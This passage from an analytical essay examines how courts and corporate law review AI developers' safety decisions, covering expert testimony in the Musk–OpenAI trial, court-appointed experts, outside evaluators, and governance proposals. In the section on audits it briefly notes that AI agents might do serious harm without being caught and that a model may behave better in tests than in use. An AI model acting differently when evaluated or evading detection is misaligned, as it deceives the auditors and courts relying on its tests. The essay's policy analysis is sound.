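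Judge Gonzalez Rogers also had doubts. "Do I find it convincing? Not really," she said at a hearing in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). But she let him testify. She explained in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that the issue was whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts, not whether she agreed with it. OpenAI could challenge his choice of factors in front of the jury.

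### What Stuart Russell could tell the jury

Musk also called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, as a witness. OpenAI moved to exclude him, describing him as a "prominent AI doomer" and his views as "dystopian", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Critics pointed out that Sam Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

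Russell offered four opinions. He said that AI is powerful and transformative, and that it poses substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it better. He also said that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite the risks, which could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

Gonzalez Rogers allowed the first three. OpenAI had argued that they were irrelevant because Russell had not examined its safety practices, but she reasoned that they could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit.

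Gonzalez Rogers excluded the fourth because it relied on numbers Russell had taken from other people. At the March hearing, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had no scientific basis for putting the risk of an existential disaster at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, and that jurors might start to fear for their families. Over a decade, those rates imply a risk of roughly 10% to 26%. Musk's lawyers answered that Russell had merely cited industry leaders' estimates in support of his view, and confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. She ruled that an expert can't simply pass on what others said outside court, and that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the value of an opinion that relied on such figures.

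Wazzan's percentages were at least as debatable as Russell's, but he had worked them out himself and could be questioned about each step. An expert who wants to give a court a probability of disaster should expect to work it out and answer questions about it in the same way.

Musk's lawyers raised the subject again on April 30, just before Russell testified. Steven Molo told the judge that "we all could die because of AI", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). This time she relied on the scope of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day, and remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks.

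Russell still told the jury about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and emotional attachments that lead some chatbot users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity.

Neither ruling is evidence that judges can't follow AI science. Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and his main opinions useful. She limited his testimony because he had taken his numbers from others and because the jury had to decide about donations and promises. In a suit over a dangerous release, the likelihood of a catastrophe could be a central issue, and she would have had to examine it much more closely.

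In other rulings, she excluded posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left, a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, partly because nobody who had written them would testify. She allowed two former directors to testify about an Economist article they had written. Much of what the public knows about safety at AI companies comes from posts, leaks and press reports, so a plaintiff will usually need the engineer who wrote a safety warning to repeat it under oath.

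A company normally can't exclude its own statements as hearsay when its opponent offers them, so the nonprofits suing Anthropic could probably use Dario Amodei's 25% estimate that things will go very badly. A judge might still think the figure would frighten a jury more than inform it.

### Help for the judge

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 706, a judge may appoint her own expert, whom both sides can question, instead of depending on the experts the two sides hire. Delaware has a similar rule. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of suits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence on whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. About two years later they reported finding no such link, and many of the remaining claims became much harder to win.

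A panel of experts could examine a disputed safety test, but the model might no longer be on sale by the time the panel reports. Finding neutral members would also be difficult, since many people who understand the newest models work or used to work for a developer, own shares in one, or have campaigned against one.

A special master is someone a judge appoints to do part of the court's work, such as sorting through millions of documents. In AI cases, masters are well suited to disputes over which logs a company must hand over and how to protect its trade secrets, but they can't take over the central dispute without the parties' consent. In 1997 the judge in a government case against Microsoft asked Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, to hear evidence on whether the company had broken an earlier settlement by tying its web browser to Windows 95. An appeals court cancelled the appointment in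 1998 because the judge had given him the central dispute without Microsoft's consent.

A technical adviser teaches the judge privately and does not testify. In the litigation over Napster, the music-sharing service, the judge used one to help her understand whether the company's filters were blocking copyrighted songs. An adviser could quickly explain what a red-team test is or why a confidence interval matters. But the parties usually can't cross-examine the adviser, so they may never learn that the judge was taught something wrong. A judge can reduce that risk by asking for written explanations or holding the lesson in open court.

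Judges may need the most help after a ruling. If a court ordered OpenAI to monitor its agents, somebody would have to check that the monitoring worked. The 2002 judgment that settled Microsoft's main antitrust case created a committee of three software experts with access to the company's source code, and the committee operated until 2011. A similar committee at an AI developer would be expensive, but the cost would be small for a company that spends billions on computing.

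### Should judges study the science?

In a case about leaded petrol, American judges argued openly about whether judges can assess technical claims. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, under a law covering fuel additives that "will endanger the public health or welfare". Lead manufacturers and refiners sued. A panel of three federal appeals judges in Washington struck down the rules because it concluded that the agency had misjudged the medical data. The full court upheld them five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) found that the opinions covered the "entire gamut" of ways judges can respond to precautionary rules.

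The majority and the dissent both examined the studies in detail. The industry relied on research in seven cities that had found few adults with high levels of lead in their blood. The agency considered that research badly flawed and preferred other evidence, including studies of policemen and car park attendants, who breathe exhaust fumes all day. The majority found this choice rational and did not ask whether it was correct. Judge Wilkey, dissenting, found too little evidence in the same record for any firm conclusion. He stressed that other parts of the government, including the White House science office, had rejected the agency's position.

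Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the rules but thought that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable", because judges with opposing views could each make a simplistic case sound plausible. He wanted courts to focus on whether the agency's procedures had exposed its evidence to criticism. Bazelon (1977), in *Coping with Technology Through the Legal Process*, described himself as technically illiterate.

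Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the rules, thought Bazelon was giving up the court's duty to review agency decisions. He summed up his own position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." Leventhal argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check whether they used them rationally, and that a judge who understood nothing of the subject could not do that. He wanted judges to learn enough background to follow an agency's reasoning, as they do in patent cases, and then to accept any rational decision, even one they would not have made.

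An account published by the D.C. Bar calls this the debate of the decade. The Supreme Court rejected part of Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which stopped courts from imposing extra procedures on agencies. Leventhal's position is closer to how courts review agencies today. The agency also turned out to be right about lead. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about a third in the late 1970s as refiners used less of it, which the court could not have known in 1976.

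In stockholders' suits, judges do roughly what Bazelon recommended, reviewing the board's process and not the substance of its decisions. But he trusted process because an agency's process is public. The Environmental Protection Agency had spent months on hearings, published three health documents and received hundreds of comments, many of them hostile. An AI developer's board may see only a slide deck from managers who want to launch, with no comments from critics.

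Leventhal's point also holds for the simplest of the five questions. A judge who reads on a slide that the model's results were "in line with expectations" will not notice what the slide leaves out unless she has some idea of what it means to break into 14 of 20 networks. She can be taught that in an afternoon, without deciding whether the model was safe.

### Outside evaluators and audits

An independent evaluator could help a court in ways that hired experts cannot. It writes its report before the dispute, so the report isn't written to win a case, and its staff can testify about what they saw. If the board received the report, the report is also evidence of what the directors knew.

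These benefits depend on how independent the evaluator is. METR says its evaluations are partly a way to try out arrangements for third-party testing, and it conducts some of them in partnership with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. No law required OpenAI to let METR test Sol. An evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill may hesitate to embarrass it, and a company that dislikes one evaluator can invite another.

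A statute could give evaluators a right of access. California's SB 53 does not. It requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any, and lawmakers dropped a requirement for outside audits before they passed the bill. Europe's AI Act is stronger because it lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model. A Commission finding that a developer had tested a model badly would not bind a Delaware judge, but a board that ignored it would be in a weak position in court.

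The biggest benefit of compulsory audits would be to give judges an easier question. When investors sue over false accounts, the judge asks whether the accounts followed published standards and whether the auditor did the checks that the profession requires. She does not have to recount the company's stock. If AI safety had comparable standards, a judge could usually ask whether the developer had passed the required tests instead of whether its testing was reasonable.

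Those standards barely exist yet. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives an idea of how much an auditor would have to examine, including the developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could do serious harm without being caught, and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. Unlike an accountant's ledger, which doesn't change when someone reads it, a model may behave better in a test than in use.

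Audits would also protect directors. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute shields directors who rely in good faith on a report from an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. A board that approved a launch after a favourable audit would almost certainly win a stockholder suit, even if the auditor had missed a grave danger. KPMG's report similarly helped AmSouth's directors. Audits would most endanger directors who received a bad one and launched anyway, and courts would need very little technical knowledge to decide those cases.

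## Should courts defer less to AI developers?

Courts should probably look harder at whether an AI developer's directors found out how a model could hurt the public, but should keep deferring on the decision to release it. Closer review would achieve little at an ordinary corporation, where directors owe their duties to stockholders. It would hold the board more tightly to stockholders' interests, which sometimes favour the riskier launch.

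### Who bears the loss

The business judgment rule encourages directors to take risks that investors want, and investors can protect themselves fairly well. A pension fund with 1% of its money in an AI developer loses only that 1% if the company collapses, and it can sell its shares if it thinks the board is reckless. A clinic that loses its patients' records to criminals using the company's model never agreed to the risk, earned nothing from it and could not spread it.

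Stockholders lose no more than the value of their shares, however much damage the company does. Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion can earn an extra $1 billion by launching a model early, but the early launch adds a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $500 billion. The disaster would wipe out the company, so the stockholders' expected loss is $0.5 billion (1% of $50 billion), and the launch looks profitable to them. Society's expected loss is $5 billion. A board that serves only its stockholders would launch, and a court applying the business judgment rule would not stop it.

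Defenders of the rule can answer that fiduciary duties exist to govern managers' dealings with investors, and that the clinic can sue for negligence. A negligence suit works if the clinic can prove who caused its loss and the company can pay. It doesn't work in the $500 billion disaster, when the company could pay at most a tenth of the damage. But closer review of directors would not help much either, because a stockholder's suit would also come after the disaster, and any damages would go to a ruined company. The disaster example mainly supports rules that apply before a launch.

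Some critics want directors to serve investors' whole portfolios, as the stockholder who sued Meta's board proposed. Laster pointed out that judges might then have to decide whether a company's decisions had harmed the economy as a whole. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the business judgment rule already lets a board consider its investors' wider holdings. A board could therefore pay for more tests because the index funds that own the company's shares also own hospitals and insurers, but nobody can force it to.

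### Executives whom nobody checks

Another argument against deference is about power. On the day Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026, Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, complained in Fortune that Musk and Altman had each offered his own stewardship as the guarantee of safe AI. He thinks regulators are years behind, and that companies' internal safety policies are now "where the real rules of AI are being drafted".

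Gatti (2025), in *Corporate Governing and the Law*, writes that when companies stand in for government, courts have treated this as business discretion. A decision about how much risk of cyberattack the public must accept therefore gets the same deference as a decision about where to build a warehouse.

A company's owners are supposed to restrain its executives, but the owners of AI start-ups often have other priorities. Weiss reports in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that deals involving corporate investors, such as big technology firms, supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to a start-up's technology. An investor who wants the technology early is unlikely to sue over a rushed launch. Ordinary venture capitalists rarely sue founders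 either, because a reputation for suing would drive other founders away.

These facts also weaken the case for closer review. Judges can't review a decision until somebody sues, so a stricter standard would matter least at the companies whose owners are most passive. Outsiders can sue too, as California did, so the claim that no court can check these executives is exaggerated, though such suits usually come after the damage.

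### Closer review of caution

A strong argument for deference is that stricter review would also apply to boards that slow development for safety. Weiss argues that deference already protects directors who take safety seriously, since they can usually give a business reason for doing so. A start-up can also ask new investors to promise not to sue over its safety decisions. However, Delaware courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and the promises cannot protect directors who intentionally breach their duty of loyalty.

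OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 without having to justify the cost to a judge. If courts deferred less, a stockholder who lost money on a pause could demand that justification.

Less deference could go wrong in a case like that of the invented company that cut its testing from eight weeks to two. Six more weeks of testing would have cost the company $100 million in sales and saved it $20 million in expected losses. A judge who strictly reviewed the decision on behalf of stockholders would approve the early launch and treat a delay as an $80 million mistake.

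The legal scholar Tomer Stein distinguishes how much a court defers from what it defers about. Lawyers often conflate the two. Critics who want courts to defer less to AI developers want to change only the amount of deference. But much of their complaint is that directors don't have to take the public's losses into account, and reducing deference wouldn't fix that.

Directors of a public benefit corporation do have to consider those losses, so closer review makes more sense for them. The safe harbor for their balancing decisions requires them to be informed, and judges could hold that directors are not informed unless they know who a model might hurt and how badly. Judges could do this without new legislation or deciding how long a company should test.

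If courts went further and reviewed the release decision itself, they would make more mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 release decisions are reckless, and a judge classifies 80% of both the reckless and the sound ones correctly. She would catch eight reckless decisions but also condemn 18 sound ones, so most of the boards she ruled against would have done nothing wrong. In practice, a larger share of the decisions that reached court would be reckless, because lawsuits usually follow accidents. Condemning a sound launch wastes money and delays a useful product, but excusing a reckless one may encourage a disaster.

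That difference is a reason to treat haste more strictly than caution, as OpenAI's certificate does on safety questions. Judges could hardly create such a rule for an ordinary corporation, where waiting too long and launching too soon can both hurt stockholders, but a legislature could.

### Paperwork, statutes and rivals

If judges reviewed safety decisions more closely, the boards of AI developers would probably respond by producing more documents, and would soon have a standard set of committee minutes and expert opinions. Mitchell (2023) argues that Delaware courts kept deferring to directors when they began to review fairness. The courts came to trust procedures, such as approval by disinterested directors, instead of managers, and they spared boards that followed those procedures.

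Some of that paperwork would be useful. Before directors can approve a memo on likely victims, somebody has to work out who the victims might be. If the company launches anyway, an injured user could use the memo to help prove that the company foresaw the danger. But lawyers know this and may advise their clients to keep the memo vague.

Legislators can hear from the clinic as well as the company, hire specialists and set a standard before anyone is hurt. They can also bind every developer at once. If a Delaware judge made one company test its model for longer, its directors could fairly object that a rival would take its customers and expose the public to the same danger. A Delaware company can also reincorporate, as Tesla did, in a state whose law protects directors more.

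Gadinis counters that Congress, even at its best, could not legislate fast enough to govern AI. But California and the European Union already impose safety duties on the largest developers, and directors who knowingly break those laws lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Legislators can therefore narrow deference without changing the rule.

### The social business judgment standard

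Under the "social business judgment standard" that Gadinis proposes, the law would make sure that companies decide carefully, but Congress would not decide what AI should do. A developer would set its safety policies through a structured and open process, with documented expert advice, named decision-makers and written reasons. Senior officers would be accountable for carrying out the policies when a model crosses a capability threshold. The company would then audit itself and report to a board committee with the independence and expertise to act.

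The proposal fits Gadinis's earlier work. He argued in *Beyond the Corporate Culture Wars* (2025) that companies can no longer separate business decisions from social ones, and his book *Corporate Ordering* (2026) includes case studies of AI companies. The Fortune essay leaves open who could sue, which side would have the burden of proof and what a judge could order.

Horton (2021) had already suggested an answer to part of this question: courts should apply enhanced scrutiny, the middle standard of review, when a stockholder challenges a decision that raises a significant issue of social policy. The board would have to show that it used a reasonable process and made a reasonable choice.

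The hypothetical board would struggle under either version. It cut the tests after an hour's discussion because a rival had announced a launch, which looks like the case-by-case discretion Gadinis objects to. A judge would ask what policy governed the length of testing, which expert had advised that two weeks was enough, and what reasons the directors had recorded. Under Horton's version, the directors would lose if they had no good answers, whereas today the stockholder loses unless she can show gross negligence or worse.

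Even so, she might win very little. Unless the legislature also changed the law on exculpation, directors who were merely careless would owe no damages. A judge could order them to reconsider, but by then the model would be on sale.

Before its next launch, the company would adopt a policy that allowed "two to eight weeks of testing, depending on risk". A consultant would write that two weeks was defensible, and a committee would record its reasons. The company could then run the same short tests and probably satisfy Gadinis's standard. Horton's requirement of a reasonable choice is harder to meet with documents, but whether two weeks is reasonable depends on whose losses the judge counts. It is reasonable if only the stockholders' losses matter, but hard to defend if the judge also counts the $200 million that the extra tests would save other people.

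Parts of Gadinis's list are already law in California, where SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. His standard would go beyond SB 53 mainly by letting a court examine how the company wrote its framework.

### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law so that every AI start-up must have a safety committee on its board, modelled on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. It would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety, drawn from universities, AI laboratories and other companies. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would cost start-ups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense.

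The standard of review would stay the same, but a judge would have some easier questions to answer. A company without a committee would be violating a statute. If the committee existed but never met, a stockholder could cite that in an oversight claim.

In the invented case, the three experts might object to cutting the tests. Fan and Nguyen do not give them a veto, so the other six directors could outvote them. The stockholder would then be worse off than before, because the minutes would show that the board had heard the objection and disagreed with it, and the business judgment rule protects that kind of choice.

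The experts might not object. As directors of an ordinary corporation, they would owe their duties to its stockholders, and Fan and Nguyen themselves describe the committee as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders". If the three followed those duties strictly, they would compare $100 million in lost sales with $20 million in savings and vote for the early launch.

A stronger version would let the committee block a release and require it to consider losses to the public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes close to this.

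The proposal also covers only start-ups, so as written it would miss Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of candidates for the committee, but it represents investors who profit when start-ups grow. A regulator or scientific academy would be a safer choice.

### Consent rights

Weiss is sceptical of designing companies to protect the public. He examines structures such as OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits and Anthropic's trust, and finds that they often don't change who has real power. Founders have knowledge that outside directors lack, and investors supply the cash and computing capacity. Even a director who cares only about the public may give in to them if the company would otherwise fail. He advises regulators to ask who controls those resources, and not to treat any structure as a benchmark for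 the industry.

Some structures can even discourage safety. In an example from Weiss, two investors each own half of a start-up worth $100 million, but one investor's payout is capped at $50 million. A new safety feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. The uncapped investor would get $60 million or $45 million, so she gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. The capped investor would get $50 million or $45 million, so he loses $2.5 million on average and has a financial reason to oppose it.

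Weiss does not ask judges to defer less, but he points to contracts that require someone's consent before the company acts, which would give judges a much easier question to decide. Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company make such contracts with its stockholders and name other "persons or bodies" whose approval it needs. An AI developer could promise a large investor that it would not shorten safety tests without the approval of an outside evaluator.

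If the invented company had made that promise and cut the tests anyway, a judge would only need to know whether the evaluator had approved. The investor could sue for breach of contract without proving bad faith or gross negligence. She could also ask for a court order before the launch if the contract entitled her to notice of any change to the tests.

Consent rights don't work if their holders don't use them. An investor who wants the model on sale can waive the promise, and an evaluator that depends on the company's goodwill may approve too easily. Other stockholders might sue the directors for making or keeping the promise, although Weiss thinks they would usually lose. He warns that investors may pay less for shares in a start-up that has given outsiders control. A famous developer can accept a lower price more easily than an unknown one, so few companies may grant these rights voluntarily.

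### A way to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter favour letting investors remove the mission's guardians by supermajority vote, a "kill switch" like Anthropic's. This would give investors a remedy that doesn't depend on a judge, without changing how courts review a decision.

In the invented case, the switch would not stop the early launch, because the directors did what most investors would want and investors would have no reason to remove them. If guardians on the board had insisted on all eight weeks of testing while the rival took the market, investors would have had a reason to use the switch.

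Fried and Reiter expect investors to hesitate when humanity is in real danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. They think investors would mostly act against guardians who had become unreasonable. But a dispute over whether to test for two weeks or eight would rarely be so clear. The longer tests would lower the chance of an incident by only one percentage point, and an investor could sincerely call it unreasonable to give up $100 million for that.

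The guardians' protection depends on how large a majority is needed to remove them. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic had not disclosed the figure, and that each of its seven founders seemed to own slightly less than 2% of the company, or nearly 14% together. The founders could have blocked a removal that required a 90% majority, but they would have needed other stockholders' votes to block one that required 75%.

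Fried and Reiter say they don't know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove. It would be safer for the public if investors could remove guardians for dishonesty or neglect but not for delaying a release, and if a judge decided whether the investors had a valid reason. Courts already decide whether a company had cause to remove a director, so they could do this without assessing a model's safety.
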